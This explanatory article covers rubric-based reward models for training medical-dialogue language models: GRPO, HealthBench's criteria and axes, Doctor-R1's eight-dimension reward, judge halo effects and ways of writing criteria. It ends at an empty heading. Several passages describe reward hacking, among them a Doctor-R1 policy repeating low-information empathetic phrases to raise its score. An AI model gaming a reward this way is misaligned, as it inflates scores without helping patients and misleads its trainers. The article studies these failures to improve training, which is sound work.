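# Rubric-based reward models for medical dialogue: scoring on several dimensions and judging meaning with language models

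## What a reward is and why medical dialogue needs a rubric

A rubric-based reward model grades a language model's replies during training. A physician or another language model lists what a good reply to a particular question would contain and what it must avoid. A second language model checks each reply against the list, and a formula turns the results into a single number that guides the training. Developers use the method for questions that have no answer key, and questions from patients are a prominent case. More than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

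### How a score changes a model

A reward is a single number that scores a model's reply, and reinforcement learning is the method that uses it to train the model. The trainer gives the language model, called the policy, a prompt such as a patient's question. The policy writes several replies, which differ because it picks each word partly by chance. A scorer gives each reply a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

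The policy learns from scores on its own responses, so nobody has to show it a correct answer. But it can only learn from differences among responses it already writes at least some of the time.

Rubric training commonly uses a version of this loop called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a reply ought to score, and uses that estimate as the baseline for the real score. GRPO does away with the second network and compares each reply with the others in its group. The size and direction of the push that a reply gets is its advantage:

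advantage = (reward of the reply − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding in excess, who writes: "forgot my warfarin last night, should i take two tonight?" The policy writes four replies, and the scorer gives them 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages come out at +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The optimiser makes the best reply likelier and the worst one less likely. The two in the middle get no push at all. (GRPO also includes a penalty for straying too far from a reference copy of the model, which the example leaves out.)

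Training uses only each reply's score relative to the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from a group whose replies all score the same. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated that this happens in 44% of groups when a checker marks answers only right or wrong. That figure is for eight answers per question on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. Rubric scores have finer steps, so groups with identical scores should be rarer.

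The advantage also applies to the whole reply, so every token (a word or part of one) gets the same value, whether it belongs to the sentence with the right dose or to the filler around it.

### Why a program cannot do the scoring

All of this depends on the scorer, which in mathematics and programming can be an ordinary program. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model puts its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule checks whether it is correct. A separate reward covers the format. For code, the scorer can run a set of tests. A wrong answer gets no reward for correctness, even if it is well written.

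Some medical questions, such as those on multiple-choice exams, also have an answer key. A worried patient's message has none, and a reply can be inadequate even if every sentence in it is correct. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) graded Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, on about 3,500 health questions. They used physicians' criteria from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs a physician would expect, so a checker that looked only for false statements would have missed the larger shortfall. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific wrong or dangerous claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

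A reply can be accurate, complete and safe and still use words the patient does not know. *Health-SCORE* (2026) includes a criterion in its list for health questions that rules out "advanced or unnecessary medical jargon".

### Preference, overall mark or rubric

Human preference is one established source of reward for text that no program can check. People pick the better of two replies, a network learns to predict their picks, and its prediction becomes the reward. Nobody has to define "better", which is convenient but is also the method's weakness. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such networks tend to rely on length, formatting and the biases of the people who compared the replies, and that they need a great many comparisons.

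DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had found them prone to reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what its designers wanted it to measure, or even while making it worse. For example, a policy might learn to write longer replies because the scorer favours length, even though the extra length doesn't help patients. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training still used learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. Those are close to the qualities that a reply to a patient needs.

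Another option is to ask a language model, the judge, for one overall score, say from 1 to 10. This needs no human comparisons and works on any question. But the judge has to work out what matters in the case each time it scores a reply, and a score of 6 doesn't show what the reply was missing.

A rubric settles in advance what matters. It is a list of criteria, each one a statement that a reply either meets or does not meet, usually with a weight. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion. Here is a rubric for the warfarin question, with the verdicts behind the four scores in the example above:

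| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to take only tonight's usual dose | +5 | met | met | not met | not met |
| Tells the patient to inform the clinic that manages the warfarin | +3 | met | not met | met | met |
| Explains in plain words that too much warfarin can cause bleeding | +2 | met | not met | met | not met |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | not met | not met | not met | met |
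| Total points | | 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Agnoli and colleagues quote the negative criterion and its weight from HealthBench. The other three criteria are illustrations. Reply D sends the patient to the clinic but also recommends two doses, so it gains 3 points and loses 8. Its final score is zero because the rule used here doesn't allow negative totals, though rules for combining verdicts differ.

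Replies B and C get the same total score, so GRPO treats them as equally good. B gives the right dose and stops. C explains the bleeding risk and refers the patient to the clinic but never answers the question. Anyone who thinks C is the worse reply disagrees with the rubric's weights and can see which ones to dispute, which would not be possible with only a total of 5 out of 10.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with overall marks as rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on roughly 3,500 HealthBench conversations, sampling 16 replies to each prompt, and tested it on another 1,000 conversations. The trained model scored 23.9% when the reward was a single overall mark, and 31.7% when the judge giving that mark also had a reference answer to compare against. It scored 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers, and 34.8% with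 the physicians' own rubrics.

The rubric did best, but the reference answer alone delivered about two thirds of the gain. Rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer reached only 32.0%. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge something specific to check against, whether a rubric or a reference answer. The methods are also more alike than their names suggest, since in these rubric runs the judge read the whole list and then gave a single score.

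Another reason for caution is that HealthBench is itself a rubric test, which favors a policy trained with rubrics. The science half of the project is somewhat reassuring, because rubric training there beat training on a plain overall mark by up to a relative 7% on a multiple-choice exam. The experiment did not include learned preference as a baseline, so it does not show whether a rubric works better.

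### Grading a finished model and training a new one

The same rubric can be used to evaluate a finished model or to provide the reward for training one. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench's rubrics only to evaluate. It tested 20 finished models on 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. The five best models scored between 0.61 and 0.63 out of a maximum of 1, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, scored 0.18.

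Training repeatedly uses the score to update the model, so a judge's mistakes can do more harm than they do in evaluation. If the judge wrongly passes one criterion in twenty, an evaluator gets a somewhat wrong number, but a trainer may get a policy that produces more and more of whatever the judge wrongly passes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the rubric reward a proxy because the optimiser pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, and the quality that the rubric's writers had in mind affects training only through that judge.

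Training also needs far more verdicts than evaluation. One pass over HealthBench takes about 48,600. The medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues has 20,166 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. At 16 replies per question and a separate verdict on every criterion, one pass would take about 2.4 million verdicts. This volume encourages trainers to use cheap judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a strong judge with a weak one, and they cite the price difference as one reason weak judges remain common.

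Researchers often split one benchmark between training and testing. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports a split of HealthBench into 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied the reward and is also the judge in HealthBench's official grading. The split keeps the policy from memorising the test questions, but it doesn't protect against flaws that GPT-4.1 consistently misses, which would inflate scores in both training and testing.

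### The design of HealthBench

Much of the evidence on medical rubrics comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations that each end with a user's message for the model to answer. According to Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria over 11 months. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, give HealthBench's median as 11 criteria per conversation.

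Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. About 30% of the criteria in the large English-language portion that Agnoli and colleagues used describe something to avoid. Each criterion also belongs to one of five dimensions, which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) list in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty.

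Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across many. For these, the benchmark includes 60,896 physician verdicts on models' replies, which can be used to check the judge. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, as the judge, agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

GPT-4.1 judges one criterion per call. It receives the conversation, the reply and the criterion, and returns a short explanation with a true or false. The instructions, which Flathers and colleagues reprint, require the reply to satisfy every part of a criterion, except that examples after words like "such as" are optional. For a negative criterion, "true" means that the fault is present, so a concise reply gets "false" on "Is overly verbose", which is the desired result. The score is the sum of points for all the criteria the reply meets,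 divided by the sum of the positive points available.

The benchmark does not fully represent conversations with real patients. Most of its conversations are synthetic, and Liu and Liu warn that they may lack the idioms, changes of subject and unexpected worries of real ones. The benchmark's conversations are also 85% English and mostly short, averaging 107.5 words.

Some criteria are also wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation that clinicians reviewed, documents several. In one conversation, the user's patient has severe chest pain and falling blood pressure, and a reply loses 8 points for advising the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line. In another, about leg cramps, a reply earns 10 points for urging immediate care if there are signs of a blood clot and loses 10 for failing to, so leaving out this advice makes a 20-point difference.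 A few such errors among 48,562 criteria hardly change the average in an evaluation, but if the chest-pain criterion were used as a reward, it would train a policy to leave out good emergency advice.

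## What the dimensions measure, from medical knowledge to patient experience

Replies B and C to the warfarin question tied at 5 points for different strengths. If each criterion is labeled with the dimension of quality it tests, a trainer can tell the replies apart by adding up the points for each dimension. Reply B then has full marks for accuracy and none for completeness, and reply C has the reverse. The trainer can also give some dimensions more weight than others, or prevent a high score on one from making up for a low score on another.

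### HealthBench's five axes

HealthBench calls its dimensions axes. The criteria in this table are illustrations, written for the warfarin patient.

| Axis | What it covers | Example criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the medical statements are correct | Tells the patient to take only tonight's usual dose |
| Completeness | Whether the reply contains everything a safe and useful answer needs | Tells the patient to inform the clinic that manages the warfarin |
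| Communication quality | Whether length, wording and structure suit the reader | Explains the bleeding risk in plain words |
| Context awareness | Whether the reply fits this person's situation and asks for missing details that matter | Asks whether the patient has missed other doses recently |
| Instruction following | Whether the reply does what the user asked, in the form requested | Keeps to one sentence if the patient asks for one |

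The score for "communication quality" is the share of available points that the reply earns on the criteria with that label, so the judge never has to rate the quality directly. This makes a vague quality checkable, but only for the aspects that the physicians wrote criteria for. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes this problem more generally, noting that a list of criteria encourages a judge to ignore whatever the list leaves out.

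HealthBench has no axis for safety or empathy. Unsafe advice to double a warfarin dose would lose points under accuracy, and a missing warning would lose points under completeness. Warmth counts only in conversations where a physician wrote a criterion about it, so a high score for communication quality doesn't show that patients would feel looked after.

### Measuring the patient's experience

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) tested AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, using criteria from three existing instruments for assessing doctors. The first, Patient-Centered Communication Best Practices, comes from a 2013 review by King and Hoppe, who found broad agreement on six things a doctor should do when talking with a patient: foster the relationship, gather information, provide information, make decisions with the patient, respond to emotions,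 and help the patient manage the illness and its treatment. The second is the UK General Medical Council's questionnaire, in which patients rate their doctor from "poor" to "very good" on things like listening, putting them at ease and involving them in decisions. The third is the marking scheme for PACES, a British clinical examination, which includes managing the patient's concerns.

Actors played patients in 149 scenarios, each time consulting both AMIE and a primary care physician by text. They rated AMIE significantly higher on 24 of 26 measures. But they filled in only the relationship part of the best-practices instrument. Specialist physicians read the consultations afterwards and rated the rest, including the response to emotions. The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, so they poorly represent patients who don't know medical terms such as "anticoagulant".

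Ratings seem to depend on who gives them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients talked to AMIE before an urgent care appointment. On the communication questions that both groups answered, clinicians tended to give higher ratings than patients did, so a judge that copied clinicians perfectly would probably overstate how patients felt. The medium matters too. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient actors scored AMIE on making them feel at ease, giving it 0.84 out of 1 by video and 0.76 by text, but its politeness scores did not differ significantly.

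A language model can take over the rating if it has a scale with a description for each level. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, built a benchmark called MAQuE this way. The model under test plays a doctor and questions simulated patients, about 2,800 of them. Ten metrics fall under five dimensions:

- **Task success:** the accuracy of the diagnosis, and how steady that accuracy is across specialties.
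- **Inquiry proficiency:** how many of the patient's facts the doctor draws out, and how relevant the questions are.
- **Dialogue competence:** whether the doctor stays in role, and whether the questions follow logically without repetition.
- **Inquiry efficiency:** the number of questions and the amount of text the model generates.
- **Patient experience:** clarity and empathy.

Some of these dimensions are easy to check. Gong and colleagues broke each patient's history into small facts, such as "lips always feel dry", and had the judge, GPT-4o-mini, check which ones the doctor obtained. Empathy has no such list, so the judge read all the doctor's questions and gave a mark from 1 to 5, where 5 means "exceptionally empathetic, warm, and reassuring", 3 means somewhat bland or mechanical, and 1 means harsh or insensitive.

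Empathy scores depend on the patient as well as the doctor. When Gong and colleagues gave the simulated patients emotions and unreliable memories, the same doctor model's empathy score rose from 0.434 to 0.717 on a scale of 0 to 1. A frustrated patient gives the doctor something to respond to, so empathy scores from different sets of patients are hard to compare.

To check the judge, seven annotators without medical training compared pairs of conversations from four models. The judge's scores correlated with their choices at 0.99 for empathy and 0.66 for clarity, but Gong and colleagues do not state whether they calculated these correlations from individual conversations or from the four models' averages. If they used the averages, neither correlation is strong evidence that the judge agrees with people. UltraMedical scored far above the other three models on empathy, and a single outlier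 among four points can push a correlation close to 1. For clarity, even if the judge's scores and the annotators' choices were unrelated, four points would produce a correlation as strong as 0.66 about a third of the time.

*EmplifAI* (2026), which had more data points, found weaker agreement between a Gemini judge and crowd workers on 100 Japanese medical dialogues per model. For one model's replies, the correlation was 0.61 for general empathy and 0.51 for empathy suited to the patient's particular emotion. Both are somewhat below the median of 0.69 that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found across 13 studies comparing judges with experts on various tasks. Where the judge and crowd workers disagreed most, the judge gave a perfect 5 to polite replies with constructive advice, which the crowd workers rated much lower.

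Empathy is hard to score partly because many studies ask which of two replies is more empathetic, even when both are equally so. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) reports that a judge agreed better with people once it could answer "equally empathetic". Empathy may also be more than one quality. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) had judges score affective empathy (emotional warmth) and cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's point of view) separately. Warmth scores varied across diagnoses while understanding scores hardly changed, a difference that a single empathy score would obscure.

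Human ratings are also an unreliable standard. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of studies comparing the two on empathy, found that all but one study used an unvalidated or custom measure, often a single question with a five-point scale.

Shared decision-making gets even less attention. MAQuE cannot measure it because its instructions forbid the doctor model from suggesting a treatment, so the model and the patient never choose one together.

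### Doctor-R1: eight scores for every turn

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, turned dimensions like these into a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter policy model, with GRPO on 100,000 simulated consultations of up to ten turns. A second copy of Qwen3-8B plays the patient and a third is the judge. The policy can also look up earlier exchanges that received high rewards.

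After each turn, the judge reads the policy's reasoning and its message to the patient, along with a real doctor's reply for reference. It writes an analysis, then scores each of eight dimensions from −5 to +5.

| Dimension | Weight | What earns −5 | What earns +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 | Harmful or unsafe advice | Spots risks unprompted and explains limits |
| Reasoning | 1.0 | Illogical, or ignores key information | Clear and medically sound |
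| Medical accuracy | 1.0 | False or harmful information | Precise, in line with guidelines |
| Information gathering | 0.8 | Irrelevant or distracting questions | Asks the most critical question |
| Faithfulness | 0.7 | Contradicts the real doctor's advice | Conveys that advice with great clarity |
| Completeness | 0.7 | Misses key points, no next step | Covers the concerns, clear next steps |
| Empathy and clarity | 0.5 | Robotic and full of jargon | Simple, reassuring, compassionate |
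| Humility | 0.5 | Unwarranted certainty | Useful, and open about uncertainty |

The scores become a reward under three rules, applied in order:

1. If safety is below 0, the reward is −1.
2. Otherwise, if reasoning or medical accuracy is below 0, the reward is −0.75.
3. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of each score times its weight, divided by 31.

The reward is the weighted total of the scores divided by the highest possible total, which is 31 (the weights add up to 6.2, and the top score is 5), so a perfect turn earns 1. In one of the paper's examples, a woman with a suspected narrowing of a kidney artery refuses a scan for privacy reasons and asks for alternatives. The policy's reply contains sensible questions about her kidney function but doesn't address her request. It gets 4 for safety, reasoning, accuracy, faithfulness and humility, 3 for information gathering and completeness,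 and 2 for empathy. The weighted total is 22.3, so the reward is 0.719.

The first two rules act as a veto, and another example shows why Lai and colleagues wanted one. A patient with a month of bronchitis mentions taking over-the-counter medicines without naming them. The policy's reply includes questions about steam therapy and wheezing but none about the medicines, and this omission risks a dangerous drug interaction. The judge's scores are 4 for accuracy, 3 for reasoning and −2 for safety. The weighted sum alone would have mildly encouraged the reply with a reward of about 0.33, but the veto sets the reward to −1.

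A vetoed turn always scores below one that passes, since even a turn that just escapes the veto and gets −5 on everything else earns about −0.52. But the reward drops sharply when the safety score falls below zero. A turn with perfect marks elsewhere earns 0.84 if its safety score is 0 and −1 if its safety score is −1, so a one-point error by a small judge model can turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse.

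At the end of the consultation, the policy gets a separate reward for its diagnosis: 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The turn scores are meant to shape how the policy reaches that diagnosis, but they may miss problems that build up slowly. Expert evaluators in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) found that chatbots' weaknesses in structure and sensitivity were more apparent in longer conversations.

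Lai and colleagues tested the resulting model on 500 HealthBench conversations and on MAQuE. They compared it with models including GPT-4.1 and Baichuan-M2, a medical model four times its size. All scores are out of 100.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B before training | Doctor-R1 | Baichuan-M2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, overall | 25.13 | 36.29 | 33.16 | 31.18 |
| HealthBench, accuracy | 28.57 | 37.84 | 33.95 | 34.78 |
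| HealthBench, communication quality | 49.35 | 64.15 | 58.01 | 60.65 |
| MAQuE, diagnosis | 49.0 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| MAQuE, clarity | 66.0 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| MAQuE, empathy | 43.2 | 93.8 | 65.2 | 75.2 |

Lai and colleagues also highlight Doctor-R1's much larger lead over Baichuan-M2 in "communication", 47.16 to 22.11. Communication here is one of HealthBench's seven themes, so the score counts every criterion in those conversations, including accuracy. The Baichuan-M2 figure also looks wrong. A model's overall score should fall between its best and worst theme scores, but Baichuan-M2's 33.16 is higher than all seven of its theme scores. Doctor-R1's lead of about 6 points on the communication-quality axis is more reliable. On 300 harder conversations, Baichuan-M2 leads on the communication theme (30.80 to 25.27) and overall (23.68 to 18.73), but Doctor-R1 still leads on the communication-quality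 axis (63.86 to 60.26).

On MAQuE, empathy more than doubled, while clarity gained less than 4 points. Doctor-R1's reward combines the two in a single dimension, and reassuring phrases may have raised that score more easily than plainer questions. Early in training, the team noticed the policy repeating empathetic statements that carried little information, so it adjusted the reward. The size of the lead in empathy is also uncertain because Baichuan-M2 scores 65.2 in these results but only 43.4 in the original MAQuE paper, and three of the researchers worked on both projects.

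Five annotators without medical training compared Doctor-R1's conversations with those of four other models, and Doctor-R1 had the highest win rate for coherence, staying in role, clarity and empathy. Two licensed physicians rated clinical competence on a scale of 1 to 5, giving Doctor-R1 4.30, Baichuan-M2 4.31 and GPT-5 about 4.0. Lai and colleagues also compared the training judge's scores with the physicians' over 40 cases. They report the rank correlation only as above 0.24, which is weak support for using that judge to assign every reward.

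### Whether judges keep the dimensions apart

Having several dimensions is useful only if the judge scores each one separately. For example, the warfarin patient could also get a reply that is accurate but frightening: "One tablet tonight, never two. Doubling it can make you bleed into your brain and die. Tell your clinic." Another reply could be kind but wrong: "Please don't worry, this happens to everyone! Just take two tonight and you'll be back on track."

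Doctor-R1's formula handles both replies sensibly if the scores are right. Suppose the frightening reply scores 4 each for safety, reasoning and accuracy, −4 for empathy and 2 for each other dimension. Its reward is 0.50. A gentler version that scores 4 for empathy would get 0.63, so training favours it. The kind reply fails on safety, so its reward is −1 regardless of its empathy score.

But the kind tone might also raise the judge's other scores. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's good impression of one quality raises their ratings of others. If the tone raised the scores for safety, reasoning and accuracy to 0, the veto would not apply. With 5 for empathy and 0 for everything else, the dangerous reply would get a small positive reward of 0.08.

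The direct test would be to rewrite the tone of many replies without changing their medical content, then check whether the accuracy and safety scores change. Neither Lai and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report such a test, so the evidence is indirect.

Some results suggest that a judge can score dimensions separately. On MAQuE, UltraMedical scored 0.877 for empathy but only 0.345 for following instructions and staying in role, while GPT-4o scored 0.522 for empathy and 0.962 for the other dimension. The same judge produced all four scores, so it was not simply favoring one model on every dimension. Gong and colleagues also found no correlation between empathy and diagnostic success, but this is less informative here because a program checked the diagnoses, so an empathetic tone could not have raised those scores.

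Doctor-R1 tests the dimensions by training the model with parts of the reward removed. When Lai and colleagues set the weights for empathy and humility to zero, the model's empathy score fell from 4.39 to 3.88 out of 5, while its score on emergency referrals barely changed (54.44 to 54.31). When they removed the veto instead, the share of unsafe responses, as counted by their own judge, rose from 0.8% to 1.8%, or from about four to nine in 500 cases. Both results suggest that the dimensions respond to their own part of the reward. The paper's tables call for some caution, however, because two differently trained versions of the model have identical scores in all 13 columns, which is almost certainly a copying error.

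The Gemini judge's explanations in *EmplifAI* also suggest spillover. When asked to explain its marks, which included marks for empathy, the judge focused on formality, correct information and suitable advice. A model's explanation does not prove how it reached its judgment, but if this one is accurate, it would explain why correct and polite replies got perfect marks that people did not endorse.

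The most careful measurement of halo, where a judge's score on one trait influences its scores on others, comes from school essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 judges that scored essays on several traits. Because good essays tend to be good in several ways, the study measured the correlation between traits that remained after accounting for this. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges, where 0 would mean no halo. On the two sets of essays that people and models scored with the same scheme, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Nobody knows whether these results carry over to medical replies, which can give a wrong dose in a warm tone.

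If human raters also show a halo effect, a judge's agreement with them cannot rule the effect out. The lay annotators ranked Doctor-R1 first on all four of their measures, but MAQuE's judge ranked six of ten other models above it for clarity. The annotators saw only four rival models, so the rankings may not conflict. The annotators may also have liked Doctor-R1's warmth and scored it higher on everything else as a result.

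To limit halo effects, judges are usually asked about one thing at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate verdicts as its main method, citing earlier work on halo effects in both people and models. HealthBench's judge already works this way, and MAQuE has a separate prompt for each patient-experience metric. Doctor-R1's judge gives all eight scores in a single response, which takes fewer model calls but makes the three scores used for the veto more easily influenced by the tone of the reply.

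## How the criteria are written

Doctor-R1's eight scales apply to any patient, so the same scales work for every conversation. Criteria for a single conversation are more specific, but someone has to write tens of thousands of them for a training run.

### What makes a criterion usable

The criterion "Gives safe advice about the missed dose" would be too vague for the warfarin rubric. It doesn't state the right dose, so a judge without that information cannot apply it, and two judges with it may differ on whether safe advice has to mention the clinic. A judge can compare a more specific version, "Tells the patient to take only tonight's usual dose and to inform the clinic that manages the warfarin", with the text of the reply, but this version checks two things at once. Reply B (right dose, no clinic) and Reply C (clinic, no dose) would both fail it and earn no more than a reply that does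 neither. Splitting it gives the first two criteria of the warfarin rubric, each of which is atomic, meaning that it checks one thing.

The judge must also be able to decide whether a reply meets a criterion from the conversation and the reply alone. It can't do this for "Leaves the patient confident about what to do", which depends on the patient's reaction, or for "Gives the dose on the prescription", which requires a document the judge isn't given.

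The weight of each criterion reflects its clinical importance. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model write the criteria and weight each one from −10 to +10. Potentially fatal errors, such as the wrong medication, get −8 to −10, minor errors get −1 to −3, and potentially life-saving advice gets +8 to +10. They also tell the model not to write penalties that begin with "Fails to" or "Does not". Such wording makes the judge answer "true" when something is absent, which is easy to get backwards. A penalty should describe a visible mistake, such as false reassurance about a serious symptom.

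Criteria can also mistakenly reward a response for leaving something out. For example, an empty reply would satisfy "The response does not mention antibiotics". *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find such criteria and rewrite or drop them. It keeps criteria that require a warning, such as that patients with eating disorders should not take the antidepressant bupropion.

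### Reusing physicians' criteria

HealthBench's criteria took a great deal of physicians' time, so trainers look for ways to reuse them. ORBIT, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses their criteria as examples:

1. A search model finds the 10 HealthBench conversations and 50 criteria closest in meaning to a new medical dialogue.
2. A second model ranks the criteria by relevance and keeps 15. The three closest conversations stay in with their full rubrics.
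3. DeepSeek-R1 reads the new dialogue and these examples, then writes 5 to 25 positive and negative criteria for the new case. The prompt forbids copying.

This produced 25,020 criteria for 2,082 dialogues, or about 12 each. The examples seem to matter a lot. With GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI) as the grader, the trained policy scored 17.89 on HealthBench-Hard, the benchmark's 1,000 most difficult conversations, compared with 10.69 for a policy trained on criteria that a model wrote without examples. The criteria written without examples were also more repetitive, with 1.29% near-duplicates across cases, compared with 0.08% for those written with examples.

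The usefulness of the criteria also depends on which model writes them. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the most useful criteria. GPT-5-Chat did worse, probably because its criteria were more generic and covered fewer specific failures. When Wang and colleagues dropped criteria that the untrained model already met most of the time, training took less computation, but the score fell from 20.2 to between 17.9 and 19.9.

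A physician reviewed 686 of the criteria and found 90.7% clinically meaningful. The rest, about one in eleven, reward or penalize something clinically irrelevant. The physician saw only cases on which judges had disagreed strongly, so the share of meaningful criteria may be higher in other cases.

ORBIT's examples come from HealthBench, the benchmark later used to test it. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ClinAlign* that this can lead to overfitting. ORBIT excludes every HealthBench-Hard conversation and filters the rest for overlap, which keeps the test questions out of training. But the policy still trains on criteria written in the same style as the test criteria, and some of its gain may come from learning that style.

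*Health-SCORE* adapts existing criteria instead of writing new ones. Researchers at the health company Optum took HealthBench's criteria for tasks such as writing clinical notes, clustered them by meaning, cleaned up the clusters by hand and derived 29 general criteria. One forbids inventing clinical details that the user did not report. For each new question, a language model rates how relevant each criterion is. Only the highly rated criteria count, 11.5 on average, and all have equal weight.

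The small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on held-out tasks with the criteria chosen in the selection step, but only 0.051 with all 29. The criteria also appeared in the policy's instructions, so irrelevant ones may have interfered with the policy's responses as well as distorting its reward.

Policies trained this way did about as well on physicians' criteria as policies trained on those criteria. They did better than policies trained on criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote from the question alone, including on HealthBench-Hard. However, a general criterion cannot include a fact such as the right dose of warfarin, so the judge has to supply it.

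### Looking up evidence and reviewing drafts

A model can also look up medical information before it writes the criteria. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that searches trusted medical websites and condenses the results into separate facts. Another step identifies what the user needs, such as a plain-language answer or a question about a missing detail. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, drafts criteria from the facts and the user's needs, then checks the draft for gaps and unsupported claims.

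Chen and colleagues tested the generated rubrics against physicians' rubrics for 254 HealthBench conversations. They split the physicians' rubrics into single requirements and had a judge check what share the generated rubrics covered, which they call clinical intent alignment. It was 50.20% for the pipeline, 40.84% for GPT-4o working from the question alone, and 6.28% for Llama-3.3-70B working the same way. Only 29.24% of the pipeline's own requirements had a counterpart in the physicians' rubrics. The rest may still be valid, since physicians don't write down everything a good reply might contain, but a policy trained on the pipeline's rubrics would learn in large part to meet requirements the physicians did not set.

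A second test shows how the missing half could weaken training. Chen and colleagues copied good replies and introduced one clinically important fault into each copy, such as a deleted warning sign or a change in urgency. The judge scored the original above the faulty copy in 38.2% of pairs with the pipeline's rubrics, 30.4% with GPT-4o's rubrics and 18.5% with no rubric. The remaining pairs under the pipeline's rubrics were all ties, which would not favor the original reply in training.

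Several teams review the criteria after drafting them. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), one model proposes criteria from a database of medical evidence and another scores them. Rejected criteria go back for revision, and accepted ones go on to human annotators.

Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) use a lighter check in *MedSonor*, a model for spoken medical dialogue. GPT-5.4 writes 8 to 12 weighted criteria per request, which are then repaired using a second prompt. This step merges duplicates, removes penalties that only restate a positive criterion in reverse, and keeps penalties for omissions only when the omission creates an immediate safety risk.

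Both of these rules would apply to the blood-clot penalty in HealthBench's leg-cramp rubric, because the penalty only reverses a reward, but a missed clot is an immediate danger. Yu and colleagues did not test the review step separately, so its effect on the trained model is unknown.

### Keeping what three models agree on

Zhu and colleagues filter criteria by agreement between models. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each independently write 20 to 30 criteria for a question, using the same reference answer where one exists. DeepSeek-V4-Pro screens the lists for medical errors and groups criteria that check the same thing. The method keeps a group only if all three models contributed to it. At most ten groups become criteria, and every rubric also gets two general criteria, on factual correctness and appropriateness.

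The finished set covers 5,166 questions. Most come from the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues, and the rest from RubricHub, a rubric dataset built by pooling criteria from different models and refining them in stages. Zhu and colleagues used only RubricHub's questions, not its criteria, and generated new criteria for them.

Two medical experts rated 136 agreed criteria and 136 criteria from a single model, covering 17 questions, without knowing which were which. Each expert rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single-model criteria. They rated 83.1% and 86.0% of the agreed criteria atomic, slightly fewer than for the single model, though the difference could be due to chance.

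This is good evidence that agreement removes trivia, but it hardly tests whether agreement removes errors, because each expert found only two medically unsound criteria among the 136 from single models. The three models were also trained on much of the same text and were often given the same reference answer, so a mistake in either could reach all three lists. The rule can also remove important criteria, such as one about a rare drug interaction that only one model lists.

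### Telling a wrong answer from a missing one

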